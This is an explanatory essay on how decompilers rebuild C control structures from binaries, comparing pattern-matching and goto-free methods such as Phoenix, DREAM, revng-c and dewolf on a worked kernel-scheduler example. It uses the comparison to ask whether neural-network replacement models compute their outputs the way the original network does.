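# Decompiled code that behaves like the binary but differs from the source, and what it shows about replacement models of neural networks

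## How one behaviour can have several program structures

A decompiler turns the machine code a processor runs into source code that people can read. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware, look for vulnerabilities in closed-source programs, and check what a patch changed. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Maurice Halstead worked on a decompiler called D-Neliac. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) places the start of the modern field in the 1990s, when Cristina Cifuentes and others divided the job into stages modelled on a compiler's.

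Decompiled code usually differs from the code the programmer wrote, and it can differ a good deal while still doing exactly what the original program does. People who build decompilers disagree about how much that matters and what they should aim for. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem when they build readable replacements for parts of a network, because they have to decide whether a replacement that gives the right outputs also computes them the way the network does.

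### From source code to binary

Much decompiler research concerns programs written in C. A C program consists of functions, each a named list of statements that run from top to bottom unless one of them changes the order. An `if` runs a group of statements only when a condition holds, and an `else` after it runs another group when the condition doesn't hold. A `while` loop repeats a group as long as a condition holds, testing the condition before each pass, and a `do-while` loop tests it after each pass. A `switch` picks one of several groups according to the value of a variable. A `goto` jumps to a labelled line in the same function. A program's source structure is the arrangement of its ifs, loops, switches and gotos.

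In the listings below, curly brackets enclose a group of statements. In conditions, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", `!` means "not", `==` means "equals" and `!=` means "differs from". Zero counts as false and any other number as true. A name followed by round brackets, such as `refresh_jobs()`, is a call: the processor runs the function of that name and then continues from where it left off.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the file of instructions is the binary. A processor has no `if` or `while`. It runs instructions in order, and some instructions make it jump to another place, either always or only when a value passes a test. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short function that takes a number `x`, computes `y` from it, and returns `finish(y)` if `x` is zero and `x + y` otherwise. The compiled version reverses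 the test, so it jumps when `x` is not zero. The call to `finish` has become a plain jump, because the function had nothing left to do afterwards. The names `x` and `y` are gone, and their values are in numbered registers, the processor's small built-in storage slots. The compiler has also added instructions that save and restore a register, which correspond to nothing in the source.

According to Abusabha and Hwang, compilation discards variable types, function boundaries and control structures, among other things. A decompiler can infer some of this. For example, if an instruction tests 32 bits of a register, the value was probably a 32-bit number. But the decompiler can only invent variable names. Priya and colleagues therefore regard any decompiled program as one representative of a class of possible sources.

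Because the ifs and loops are gone, a decompiler first rebuilds a control-flow graph, which is less structured than the source code. It divides the instructions into basic blocks, which are sequences that control can enter only at the top and leave only at the bottom. These blocks are the graph's nodes. An edge leads from one block to another wherever control may pass between them, and is labelled with the condition under which it does. An `if` with an `else` forms a diamond, in which one block branches to two alternatives that meet again at a later block. A loop creates an edge back to an earlier block. In a later stage, called structuring, the decompiler turns the graph back into ifs, loops and switches, and here one behaviour can come out in several arrangements.

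### Three versions of one function

Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, give an example based on the job scheduler in the Linux kernel. With some names shortened or changed and the types left out, it looks like this:

```c
schedule_job(more, fast, mode)
{
    if (more && fast) {
        complete_job();
        if (mode == EARLY_EXIT)
            goto closing;
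        next_job();
    }
    refresh_jobs();
    if (fast)
        fast_unlock();
closing:
    complete_job();
    log_workers();
    return job_status(fast);
}
```

The function receives two flags, `more` and `fast` (`needs_next` and `fast_job` in the original), and a mode. The programmer wrote the `goto` in the original source so that, in one case, the function skips the middle part and goes to the closing steps.

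Basque and colleagues compiled this with GCC, a widely used C compiler, at its optimisation level O2, and then decompiled the binary with several structuring methods that they had reimplemented in one tool. One was DREAM, which Yakdan and colleagues (2015), in *No More Gotos*, designed so that its output never contains a `goto`:

```c
schedule_job(more, fast, mode)
{
    if (more && fast) {
        complete_job();
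        if (EARLY_EXIT != mode) {
            next_job();
            refresh_jobs();
        }
    }
    if (!more || !fast)
        refresh_jobs();
    if (fast && (!more || EARLY_EXIT != mode))
        fast_unlock();
    complete_job();
    log_workers();
    return job_status(fast);
}
```

Another was Phoenix, an older method that prints a `goto` when it finds nothing better:

```c
schedule_job(more, fast, mode)
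{
    if (more && fast) {
        complete_job();
        if (EARLY_EXIT == mode)
            goto LABEL_4012eb;
        next_job();
        refresh_jobs();
        goto LABEL_4012d3;
    }
    refresh_jobs();
    if (!fast)
        goto LABEL_4012eb;
LABEL_4012d3:
    fast_unlock();
LABEL_4012eb:
    complete_job();
    log_workers();
    return job_status(fast);
}
```

The decompiler could not recover the original parameter names and printed `a0`, `a1` and `a2`. The listings use `more`, `fast` and `mode` throughout for easier comparison. The two flags, and whether `mode` equals `EARLY_EXIT`, give eight cases, few enough to trace by hand. Every case ends with calls to `complete_job`, `log_workers` and `job_status`, so the table lists only the calls before those three. The last three columns count the tests each version performs, given that C stops evaluating an "and" at the first false part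 and an "or" at the first true one.

| `more` | `fast` | `mode` | Calls before the ending, in all three versions | Tests: source | Tests: DREAM | Tests: Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | `EARLY_EXIT` | `complete_job` | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| yes | yes | other | `complete_job`, `next_job`, `refresh_jobs`, `fast_unlock` | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| yes | no | `EARLY_EXIT` | `refresh_jobs` | 3 | 5 | 3 |
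| yes | no | other | `refresh_jobs` | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| no | yes | `EARLY_EXIT` | `refresh_jobs`, `fast_unlock` | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| no | yes | other | `refresh_jobs`, `fast_unlock` | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| no | no | `EARLY_EXIT` | `refresh_jobs` | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| no | no | other | `refresh_jobs` | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In all eight cases, the three versions make the same calls in the same order and return the same value, but their code differs. `refresh_jobs` appears once in the source and twice in each of the other two. DREAM's version repeats conditions that the programmer wrote once. Phoenix's version has three gotos, one from the source and two that are spurious, meaning they have no counterpart in the source.

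The compiler added the second `refresh_jobs`. When both flags are set, the later test of `fast` always succeeds, so GCC copied `refresh_jobs` into the first branch and made that branch jump past the test. This optimization, called jump threading, also explains the one row where the number of tests differs, with four for the source and three for Phoenix. The binary skips a test that the source contains. Phoenix's version skips it too because it is built from the binary's graph, so in that row the decompiled code shows what the processor does more accurately than the source does.

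DREAM's version tests the flags and the mode again after several calls have run, so it is equivalent to the source only if nothing has changed them in the meantime. *SoK: No Goto, No Cry?* (Behner, Enders and Padilla, 2025) makes this point with another small graph, where an assignment in one block would have made DREAM's arrangement wrong and left the other decompilers' output right. In `schedule_job`, the three parameters don't change, because they are the function's own copies and no statement assigns to them. The table also treats `EARLY_EXIT` as a constant, but its name survives in the decompiled text, which suggests that the test program kept it as a stored variable. If `next_job` changed that variable, the DREAM version as printed could skip `fast_unlock` where the source would call it.

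### Structuring by pattern matching

Phoenix belongs to the oldest family of structuring methods, which use a list of patterns. Each pattern is the shape that one C construct produces in a control-flow graph. The decompiler finds a part of the graph that matches a pattern, replaces it with a single node, records which construct the node represents, and searches again.

Suppose a graph begins with a block that tests a condition *c1* and branches left or right. Both branches lead to a block that tests *c2* and either returns to the top or exits. The top block and its two branches match the pattern for if-then-else, so the decompiler collapses them into one node. That node and the block that tests *c2*, with its edge back to the top, now match the pattern for a `do-while` loop, so the decompiler collapses them too, leaving a single node. Expanding the collapsed nodes from the outside in gives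 the program `do { if (c1) {...} else {...} } while (c2)`. The decompiler processes inner parts first because an outer construct often becomes recognisable only after its contents have been collapsed into single nodes.

Real graphs don't always collapse this neatly. In the compiled `schedule_job`, the call to `fast_unlock` sits in a block with two incoming edges, one from the test of `fast` and one from the branch that has just run `next_job` and the copied `refresh_jobs`. The pattern for an `if` doesn't match, because it requires that control can reach the body only through the test. The decompiler then deletes one edge from the graph, puts a label in front of the target block, and prints a `goto` at the end of the block the edge came from. The program still makes the jump, and the remaining graph is simpler. This is how `goto LABEL_4012d3` ends up in Phoenix's version. Basque and colleagues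 attribute the other spurious `goto` to Phoenix's lack of a pattern for a special case of `if`.

Hex-Rays and Ghidra, the two decompilers that come up most often in this literature, work in similar ways. Hex-Rays is the commercial standard and ships with the disassembler IDA Pro. Ghidra is free and was released by the US National Security Agency. Behner and colleagues class both as pattern-matching, as do Basque and colleagues. Ghidra's documentation for the relevant code, the *CollapseStructure Class Reference*, lists separate rules for straight sequences, combined conditions, an `if` with and without an `else`, three kinds of loop, and switches. Ghidra applies the rules until none fits, then selects an edge, marks it as a `goto` and continues. Hex-Rays adds some techniques, such as copying a `return` statement to avoid a jump. Its version of `schedule_job`, which Basque and colleagues showed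 in their conference slides, arranges the same calls in a fourth way. It opens with the opposite test, and one of its gotos jumps into the middle of another branch.

### Phoenix and the case for patterns

The best argument for this way of working comes from the Phoenix project. In *Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring*, Schwartz, Lee and colleagues (2013) found two faults in the pattern matching used at the time, fixed both, and then tested whether the decompiled programs still worked. Earlier researchers had rarely tested this. They had mostly reported how much shorter the output was than the assembly code, or judged readability on a few examples.

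One fault was that the published algorithms could change what a program does. They descended from structural analysis, which compiler writers invented to speed up data-flow analysis, the study of which values can reach which points of a program. Data-flow analysis only requires information about which blocks control can reach from which others, but a decompiler also needs the conditions under which control reaches them.

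Schwartz and colleagues show the failure on a loop with two exits. The loop's first block exits if `x = 1`. Otherwise a second block runs, which exits if `y = 2` and repeats the loop if not. The old loop pattern allowed exits, so the algorithm collapsed the whole loop into one node with two outgoing edges, labelled `x = 1` and `y = 2`. Because the node had two outgoing edges, the next step classified it as the start of an if-then-else. If both conditions hold, the original program takes the `x = 1` exit because it tests `x` first. The collapsed graph doesn't record that order, so it allows either exit. A bug checker running on such output could report a bug that the real program doesn't have.

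Schwartz and colleagues required every pattern to be semantics-preserving, meaning that each collapse must leave the program's behaviour unchanged on every input. A pattern in Phoenix therefore has to match the conditions as well as the shape. An if-then-else needs two edges with exactly opposite conditions, and a switch needs conditions that are mutually exclusive. The general loop pattern has no outgoing edges, so before collapsing such a loop, Phoenix converts each exit into a `break`, a `continue` or a `goto` inside the loop's body, preserving the order of the exits.

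The other fault was that the older algorithms stopped at the first part of a graph they couldn't match and wrote that whole part with gotos. Phoenix removes a single edge, records it as a `goto`, and tries the patterns again, repeating this as needed. Schwartz and colleagues call this iterative refinement. It can produce fewer gotos because removing one well-chosen edge can let the patterns match everything around it. When Phoenix has no better guide, it prefers to remove an edge between two blocks if neither dominates the other. (A block dominates another if every path from the start of the function to the second passes through the first.) Such edges cut across the program's nesting, so the edges that remain reflect more of its structure.

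Phoenix also changed the rule for what lies inside a loop. Code that runs just before a `break` never returns to the top of the loop, so the standard definition put it outside, and the decompiled code needed gotos to reach it. Phoenix counts it as inside, where a programmer would have written it.

Schwartz and colleagues tested this on GNU coreutils, a set of 107 standard Linux command-line programs that comes with its own tests. No decompiler could handle every function, so they took each original program and swapped in decompiled functions one at a time, keeping each one that linked without an error. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests. Phoenix produced 60 correct programs and Hex-Rays 28. Two of the 28 passed trivially, because Hex-Rays had produced nothing for them and they contained only original code. With the older patterns restored, Phoenix produced only 46.

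The Phoenix evaluation measured structure by counting gotos in the 8,676 functions that both Phoenix and Hex-Rays could decompile. Phoenix's output contained 40 gotos and Hex-Rays's contained 51. Phoenix's count rose to 73 without the new rule for loops, and to 1,229 without iterative refinement. The paper's claim that Phoenix recovers thirty times more structure than earlier algorithms is based on the last figure.

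The drop from 60 to 46 is the strongest evidence about structuring in these results, because only the patterns changed between the two runs. The margin over Hex-Rays is harder to interpret. Its makers say they don't intend its output to be recompiled, and Schwartz and colleagues had to write a translator before GCC would accept it. The results also include errors from other stages. Phoenix failed on 47 of the 107 programs, and Schwartz and colleagues trace most of those failures to the component that infers variable types. Passing a test suite is also weaker evidence than preserving behaviour on every input, and the goto count treats every goto as a failure, even if the programmer wrote it.

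Regardless of those numbers, the method has an advantage. Basque and colleagues, who built a rival, report that Phoenix adds neither redundant conditions nor redundant code. Each construct it prints corresponds to a piece of the binary's graph, and each `goto` to a jump the binary can make, so a reader can see exactly where no pattern matched. The method's weakness is that optimising compilers produce more shapes than anyone can list as patterns. Behner and colleagues point out that a graph that fits no known pattern may still have a natural C structure, which the decompiler then misses.

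### What a reconstruction can match

Decompiled code can match the original in its final behaviour, its sequence of steps, or its source structure. It can match in one of these ways but not in another.

A program's final behaviour is what it returns, prints or writes for each input. Two programs can have the same final behaviour and almost nothing else in common. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop while the other computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both give the same answers as long as the numbers fit in the machine's registers.

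DeCompCert gives nearly the strongest possible guarantee that decompiled code behaves like the binary. It decompiles the output of one compiler, CompCert, and has a machine-checked proof that whenever it accepts a result, the original assembly code matches every defined behaviour of the C program it prints. However, on the Arm processors in question, dividing by zero gives zero, whereas C leaves it undefined, so `x/y` in the C program specifies less than the instruction it came from. Exact equivalence is guaranteed only if someone also shows that the C program never does anything undefined.

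The same tool recovers almost nothing of the source structure. Priya and colleagues gave it the exact types of all functions and ran it on 3,173 pieces of software, mostly single source files, and it reconstructed all of them. The output uses labels and gotos, with no structured loops or source-level switches. It contains about four times as many tokens (words and symbols) as the original and seventeen times as many local variable declarations. Proving that code behaves like the binary evidently does very little to constrain how the code is arranged.

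Agreement in the sequence of steps lies between these. The loop and the formula for the sum don't take the same steps. The three versions of `schedule_job` do if only the calls count as steps, but not if the tests count as well, so any claim that two programs take the same steps has to specify what a step is. *CF-GKAT* (Zhang, 2024) does this formally. The algebra it builds on treats each basic action as an opaque symbol, and two programs are equivalent when they can produce the same traces, meaning the same actions in the same order under the same conditions. Zhang extended the algebra to programs with `goto`, `break` and `return`, kept the running time of the equivalence check nearly linear, and used the check to validate output from Ghidra. *Outrunning Big KATs* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in Ghidra found with faster algorithms for the same kind of check. For control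 flow, a tool can therefore determine whether two programs take the same steps without anyone having to judge which is more readable.

Matching the source's structure does not guarantee the other two kinds of match. In the second row of the table, the source performs a test that the binary leaves out, so a decompiler that reproduced the source exactly would describe the binary's steps slightly less accurately than Phoenix does. Which match to ask for depends on whether the reader wants to know what the programmer meant or what the machine does.

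Researchers can also swap parts of a neural network for others with nearly the same outputs. A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set in training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. In the networks behind language models, many layers are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), whose individual units seldom have a meaning that a person can name. A replacement model is the original network with some components, usually the MLP layers, swapped for transcoders. A transcoder is a much wider layer trained to predict the original layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers call these units features and hope that each will have a meaning people can understand. They trace which features influence which others, and read the result as an account of how the network reached its answer. That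 account is true only if the replacement computes its result by the same steps as the network, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. Comparing outputs tests only final behaviour, and only on the inputs that someone tried.

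## The case for removing every goto

Phoenix prints a `goto` wherever none of its patterns match. Other researchers think a decompiler should never do that, and they have designed structuring methods that produce no `goto`s. One of their reasons is readability. In *No More Gotos*, Yakdan and colleagues, who built DREAM, report that Hex-Rays turned a sample of the Zeus malware into 49,514 lines of C with 1,571 `goto`s, about one every 32 lines. A reader who comes to a label in such code has to find every `goto` that jumps to it before knowing what has already run.

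Edsger Dijkstra made the general argument against `goto` in a 1968 letter, which set off a long dispute among programmers. He held that people are better at grasping fixed relations than at picturing processes in time, so the text of a program should follow the order of its execution as closely as possible. Leroy (2024) reproduces the letter in *The birth of control structures*, a lecture at the Collège de France, and adds that in a language built from ifs and loops, the meaning of a statement depends only on the statements inside it. A `goto` into the middle of a loop destroys that property, because the loop's behaviour then depends on code outside it.

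The other reason is that many security tools work only on source code, so an analyst with only a binary must decompile it before using them. Source-based tools can also be much faster. For taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through a running program, Yakdan and colleagues cite a source-based tracker that slowed server programs by 0.65% on average, while the fastest tracker for binaries had an overhead of 150% to 300%. Those figures support decompiling in general. The case for removing every `goto` still rested more on argument than on measurement in 2015. The paper cites a compiler textbook for the claim that structured code is easier to analyse than code with gotos, and Dijkstra's letter for the claim that it is easier to read.

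Behner and colleagues note that pattern matching remains the usual method in both commercial and open-source decompilers. But no list of patterns covers every control-flow graph, so a decompiler that never prints a `goto` needs a method that works on all of them.

### What the Böhm–Jacopini theorem allows

Boehm and Jacopini (1966), in *Flow Diagrams, Turing Machines, and Languages with only Two Formation Rules*, proved that every program with gotos has an equivalent that uses only sequences, choices and loops, provided that it may use extra variables. They also gave a procedure for finding the equivalent, so in principle every goto can be removed.

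Many books and papers credit them with a simpler proof than the one they published. Leroy finds the simple version in a letter by D. C. Cooper from 1967, and reports that David Harel traced the idea back to Stephen Kleene's work in 1936. It works for any number of blocks, and three are enough to show it:

```c
one:    fetch();
        if (empty) goto three;
two:    handle();
        if (again) goto one;
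three:  finish();
```

Number the blocks and add a variable, `pc`, that holds the number of the block to run next. Replace every jump with an assignment to `pc`, make each block one case of a `switch`, and put the `switch` in a loop that runs until `pc` is zero:

```c
pc = 1;
while (pc != 0) {
    switch (pc) {
    case 1: fetch();  if (empty) pc = 3; else pc = 2; break;
    case 2: handle(); if (again) pc = 1; else pc = 3; break;
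    case 3: finish(); pc = 0; break;
    }
}
```

(A `break` here ends a case. Inside a loop and outside a `switch`, it leaves the innermost loop.) Apart from the bookkeeping on `pc`, the new program makes the same calls and the same tests in the same order. It is also no easier to read. The jumps are still there as assignments, and every program that goes through this procedure comes out with the same outline, one `switch` inside one loop. The theorem therefore settles only that goto-free output is possible. A useful decompiler has to find a better goto-free program, such as this one:

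```c
do {
    fetch();
    if (empty)
        break;
    handle();
} while (again);
finish();
```

This version needs no extra variable, because `break` can leave a loop from the middle. How much a goto-free program has to add depends on which constructs the language offers. S. Rao Kosaraju made this precise in 1974, in work that Leroy summarises, by asking when one set of constructs can replace another without copying code or adding variables. Under those limits, plain `while` loops can't even replace `do-while`. A `do-while` body runs once before the first test, so the rewritten program must either contain the body twice or use a true-or-false (Boolean) variable to force the first pass.

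The same limit applies to code without loops. Suppose one test chooses between two further tests, and one outcome of each of those leads to the same block. Ifs alone cannot express this with a single copy of the shared block and no added variable. In the compiled `schedule_job`, `fast_unlock` is such a block. Leroy shows three ways to handle this: copying the block, setting a Boolean and testing it later, or putting the code in a loop that runs only once and leaving it with `break`.

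Single-pass loops can replace many gotos. W. W. Peterson, T. Kasami and N. Tokura proved in 1973 that if every loop in a control-flow graph has a single entry, ifs, endless loops and early exits are enough to reproduce the graph without copying code or adding variables. However, an exit may have to leave several nested loops at once, which C's `break` can't do. If a loop has two entries, these constructs can't reproduce the graph without copied code or a new variable.

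For `schedule_job`, one level is enough. If everything from the first `if` to the call to `fast_unlock` goes inside a loop that runs once, `break` can replace `goto closing`. A critic could fairly object that this `break` is still a `goto`. DREAM's designers allow `break` because it leads only to the code after the loop, whereas a `goto` can lead anywhere in the function.

*The Böhm–Jacopini Theorem Is False, Propositionally* (Kozen and Tseng, 2008) shows that the theorem fails at the propositional level, where actions and tests are opaque symbols, as they are in the algebra behind Zhang's equivalence checker. It fails because it depends on variables to record which way control went, and programs at that level have no variables.

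### How DREAM builds ifs from conditions

DREAM works from the conditions on a graph's edges rather than the graph's shape. It is based on two observations. Every `if` or loop has one place where control enters and one place where it goes afterwards. The conditions under which control reaches each block also show how constructs are nested. For example, if one block runs when *c* holds and another runs when *c* and *d* both hold, the second probably belongs in an `if (d)` inside an `if (c)`.

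DREAM first finds the loops by searching for back edges. It then visits the blocks from the end of the function towards the start, so that it handles inner constructs before outer ones. At each block, it collects all the blocks that this one dominates. If control leaves that set for only one successor, DREAM can structure the set as a region, whatever it looks like inside. It turns the region into code, replaces it with a single node, and continues.

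For a region without loops, the central step is to compute a reaching condition for every block: the condition under which control gets from the region's first block, the header, to this one. Write *R*(*n*) for the reaching condition of block *n*, and *t*(*v*, *n*) for the condition on the edge from *v* to *n*. The header's condition is "true", and for every other block

*R*(*n*) = the "or", over all blocks *v* with an edge to *n*, of [*R*(*v*) and *t*(*v*, *n*)].

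DREAM processes the blocks in an order that puts each one after all its predecessors, so one pass is enough.

In the compiled `schedule_job`, let *early* stand for `mode == EARLY_EXIT`. The blocks between the first test and the closing steps have these conditions:

| Block | Where control comes from | Reaching condition |
|---|---|---|
| first `complete_job` | the tests of both flags | *more* and *fast* |
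| `next_job`, copied `refresh_jobs` | the block above, if not *early* | *more* and *fast* and not *early* |
| other `refresh_jobs` | the tests of the flags, if either fails | not *more* or not *fast* |
| `fast_unlock` | the second block always; the third if *fast* | see below |

The last condition combines two edges:

*R*(`fast_unlock`) = (*more* and *fast* and not *early*) or ((not *more* or not *fast*) and *fast*)

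In the right-hand part, "not *fast*" and "*fast*" can't both hold, so only "not *more* and *fast*" is left. Both halves then contain *fast*, which can move to the front:

*R*(`fast_unlock`) = *fast* and ((*more* and not *early*) or not *more*) = *fast* and (not *more* or not *early*)

This is the condition in front of `fast_unlock` in DREAM's version of the function, which the algorithm derived from the paths. No statement in the source contains it, and the processor never evaluates it as a whole.

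At this stage the program is a flat list in which every block has its own `if`. DREAM then groups the blocks in three steps. First, it turns blocks with exactly opposite conditions into an `if` and its `else`, and puts blocks whose conditions share a factor inside a common `if`. This puts `next_job` inside the `if` that guards `complete_job`, with only the mode test left in front of it. When no more blocks share conditions, DREAM combines comparisons of one variable with several constants into a `switch`. Finally, it turns sets of mutually exclusive blocks that together cover every case into a chain of `else if`.

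Under the published rule, the other `refresh_jobs` should be in an `else`, since its condition is the opposite of the one on `complete_job`. Basque and colleagues' printed output puts it in a separate `if`, so some of the repetition in that listing may come from their reimplementation rather than the method.

### Loops, and loops with several ways in or out

To structure a loop, DREAM collects the blocks on every path that leads from the loop's first block back to it, then adds neighbouring blocks that control can reach only from inside the loop. Like Phoenix's rule, this keeps inside the loop any code that runs just before a `break`. But Phoenix assumes that the code after the loop directly follows either the loop's first block or the block that jumps back, and it prints gotos when that assumption is wrong.

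DREAM then writes the loop as an endless one with a `break` at each exit, structures the body like any other code, and applies six rewriting rules until none fits. If the body starts with `if (c) break`, the loop becomes a `while` loop that runs as long as `c` is false. If the body ends with that statement, the loop becomes a `do-while` loop. Another rule covers a body that is an `if`-`else` in which only the `else` part can leave the loop. The `if` part becomes its own `while` loop, because control keeps returning to it until its condition fails.

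Yakdan and colleagues tried this on a small function whose loop continues when `a` is above 1 and `b` is at most 10, or when `a` is at most 1 and `b` is at most 100. Hex-Rays printed a `while` loop on `a > 1`, with one `goto` out of it and another back into its middle. DREAM printed a single `while` loop with both alternatives in its condition. The goto-free version is clearly better here, though the researchers chose the example to show the method's strength.

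If a loop has several entries, DREAM changes the graph before structuring it. It numbers the entries and sends them all to a new first block, which tests a new variable and jumps to the entry with that number. The normal entry is number zero, and DREAM resets the variable to zero afterwards so that later passes run as usual. The variable works like Cooper's `pc`, but only for the entries of one loop. If a loop has several exits, DREAM sends them all to a new block after the loop, which checks which exit the program took. In both cases DREAM avoids copying code, to keep the output short.

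In the dissertation *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*, Yakdan (2018) argues that these steps are enough for every graph. Williams showed that five basic structures account for all unstructured flow diagrams: a branch that cuts across an `if`, a loop with several exits, a loop with several entries, two overlapping loops, and two loops that start at the same block. Yakdan uses this result and shows that DREAM can write each of the five without a `goto`.

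### DREAM's results

To test whether structuring preserves behaviour, Yakdan and colleagues ran the algorithm on the control-flow graphs of functions in GNU coreutils, replaced the original code with the output, and ran the programs' own tests. All 1,530 functions that they could process passed, and none of their 129 gotos remained. They took the graphs from source code rather than binaries so that errors in other stages couldn't affect the result, but this meant that no optimising compiler had changed the graphs. The test also left out 208 functions that the parser couldn't handle, which contained 90 of the 219 gotos in the source. The excluded functions therefore probably included a disproportionate share of those with the most tangled control flow.

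"No More Gotos" compares its decompiler with others on the same binaries that Schwartz and colleagues used to evaluate Phoenix, but it counts functions differently. It removes duplicates, since only 3,141 of the 14,747 functions are distinct, and it includes functions that couldn't be recompiled after decompilation.

| Distinct functions | Number | Gotos: DREAM | Gotos: Phoenix | Gotos: Hex-Rays | Lines: DREAM | Lines: Phoenix | Lines: Hex-Rays |
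|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recompilable only | 785 | 0 | 31 | 28 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| all that the three tools decompiled | 1,821 | 0 | 4,231 | 2,949 | 107,000 | 164,000 | 135,000 |

The difference between the rows weakens the earlier evidence for Phoenix. Its low goto count covered only functions that recompiled, and almost all the gotos are in functions that did not.

DREAM produces no gotos by design, so its count of zero doesn't measure the quality of its code. Length is more informative, and DREAM did well on it too. Its version was the shortest, or tied for shortest, for 75.2% of the 1,821 functions, against 31.3% for Hex-Rays and 0.7% for Phoenix. On three malware samples it produced 42,000, 24,000 and 7,000 lines, where Hex-Rays produced 53,000, 28,000 and 9,000. Structuring doesn't account for all of the difference, because DREAM also recognises common library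 functions that the compiler has inserted in full, such as `strcpy`, and replaces each with a one-line call. Line count is also an imperfect measure, because a line with ten comparisons counts the same as a line with one.

The method's weak point is that its conditions can become long. Binary Ninja, a commercial analysis platform, has a decompiler that also computes conditions from the graph. Its blog (2024) describes a block that control reaches either when `x` equals 4 or through the default case of a `switch` on `y`. The guard in front of that block contains nine comparisons, seven of which only exclude the other cases of the `switch`. An enclosing `if` makes the guard even longer, and according to the developers, large optimised programs produce conditions that are orders of magnitude worse. The decompiler therefore prints a `goto` in some places where a condition would otherwise grow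 too large.

### Combing, which copies code instead

*A Comb for Decompiled C Code* (Gussoni, Di Federico and colleagues, 2020) describes revng-c, a decompiler that also aims for goto-free output but copies code where DREAM repeats conditions. The slides of the talk, rev.ng's *A Comb for Decompiled C Code* (2020), give the rule. For a block that ends in a test, revng-c finds the first later block that every path from the test must pass through. The test has to dominate every block in between, so if control can also reach one of them without passing the test, revng-c copies that block to give each route its own. After this "combing", the graph consists of nested diamonds, which are trivial to write as ifs.

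Before revng-c can comb a loop's body like any other region, it has to make the body loop-free. It replaces each exit with a `break` node and each jump back to the start with a `continue` node, named after the C statement that begins the next pass. If a loop has an extra entry, revng-c copies the blocks that control would run through after entering there.

A later step removes some of the copies. Suppose the combed code tests *A*, then tests *B* if *A* holds, and runs a copy of the same block if either test fails. The later step detects that the two blocks are copies of one original and merges them, giving `if (A && B) ... else ...`. Before combing starts, a step that Gussoni and colleagues call untangling reduces the copying by separating some paths to the function's exit.

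Without untangling, the rule gives roughly this for the part of `schedule_job` before the closing steps:

```c
if (more && fast) {
    complete_job();
    if (mode != EARLY_EXIT) {
        next_job();
        refresh_jobs();
        fast_unlock();
    }
} else {
    refresh_jobs();
    if (fast)
        fast_unlock();
}
```

`fast_unlock` now appears twice, and the long condition in front of it is gone. In all eight cases, this version makes the same calls as the binary and the same tests in the same order. This is because when a decompiler only copies blocks, every path through the new graph repeats a path through the old one. DREAM's version makes up to eight tests where the binary makes three.

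Gussoni and colleagues evaluated revng-c on coreutils with cyclomatic complexity, which for a single function is the number of two-way branches plus one. They report that their method adds 40% to 50% less complexity than its competitors do. The slides have the figures for each optimisation level, from O0 (almost none) to O3:

| Level | Added complexity: revng-c | Added complexity: Hex-Rays | Added complexity: Ghidra | Size after copying, relative to before |
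|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 11% | 12% | 16% | 1.07 |
| O1 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 1.10 |
| O2 | 36% | 60% | 72% | 1.15 |
| O3 | 78% | 86% | 94% | 1.32 |

The claim of 40% to 50% fits level O2, where 36 is 40% less than 60 and 50% less than 72. At the other levels the advantage ranges from 8% to 35%. The method printed no gotos at any level, while Hex-Rays printed between 1,010 and 2,370 and Ghidra between 1,370 and 2,622. But cyclomatic complexity favors a method that copies code, because a second copy of a block without a branch doesn't increase it. The last column shows the growth that this measure misses, which is modest except at O3.

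### dewolf's changes to DREAM

In *dewolf* (2023), Enders, Behner and colleagues chose between the two approaches for a new decompiler. They rejected Combing because it can duplicate large pieces of code even with untangling, though they conceded that there is no general rule for whether copied code or a more complicated structure is worse. They built on DREAM++, Yakdan's extension of DREAM that simplifies expressions and gives variables more meaningful names.

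The structuring algorithm stayed almost the same. dewolf can print `continue`, which DREAM never does, and it finds more `for` loops and switches. Most of the other changes affect how conditions are written and how many variables there are. DREAM++ simplified its conditions with two general tools, SymPy and the theorem prover z3. SymPy was too slow, and z3 sometimes produced conditions that were correct but harder to read. For example, it could replace the condition that an unsigned number is at most 25 with two conditions, that its upper 27 bits are zero and that its lower 5 bits are at most 25. Enders and colleagues wrote their own logic engine for the kinds of conditions that occur in machine code.

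Their example is a function that encrypts a string with a key in one short `for` loop. Their reimplementation of DREAM++ printed ten local variables and an endless loop with a `break`. dewolf printed two local variables and a `for` loop. Neither output contains a `goto`, so the goto count doesn't measure any of the improvement.

Most decompilers print a `switch` only if the binary contains a jump table, the list of addresses that compilers often generate for one. Drawing on surveys of users, Enders and colleagues argue that a decompiler should print a `switch` wherever that makes the code clearer, and more generally needn't keep to the structure of the assembly code as long as behaviour stays the same. In this respect they go further than the builders of DREAM. Theirs is the most consistent form of the goto-free position, since it lets the decompiler choose the structure for the reader's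 benefit.

### When a condition changes before its second test

That freedom depends on the code's behaviour staying the same, and a method that repeats conditions may change that behaviour whenever a variable can change between two tests of the same condition.

A programmer who implemented DREAM's algorithm for Radeco, a decompiler library from the free radare project, reports in *GSoC 2018* (2018) that the output can evaluate conditions at the wrong time. In a control-flow graph, a condition's value is fixed when control enters the block that tests it. DREAM's reaching conditions move the test down to each block that depends on it, and other blocks that run in between may change the value. Grouping blocks under a common `if` moves some of the tests back up, but not all. The programmer also found that the output evaluates some conditions earlier than the graph does.

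The DREAM decompiler has a safeguard against the main problem. It looks for conditions that occur more than once in the output and checks whether any variable in them may change between two uses. If so, it stores the first result in a Boolean variable and reuses it. In the 2015 version, the check covers assignments to the variable, calls that use it, and expressions that take its address, provided they are on a path between the two uses. Yakdan later extended the address check to the whole function. The narrower check would miss cases where a program saves a variable's address before the first test and uses it to change the variable after the test.

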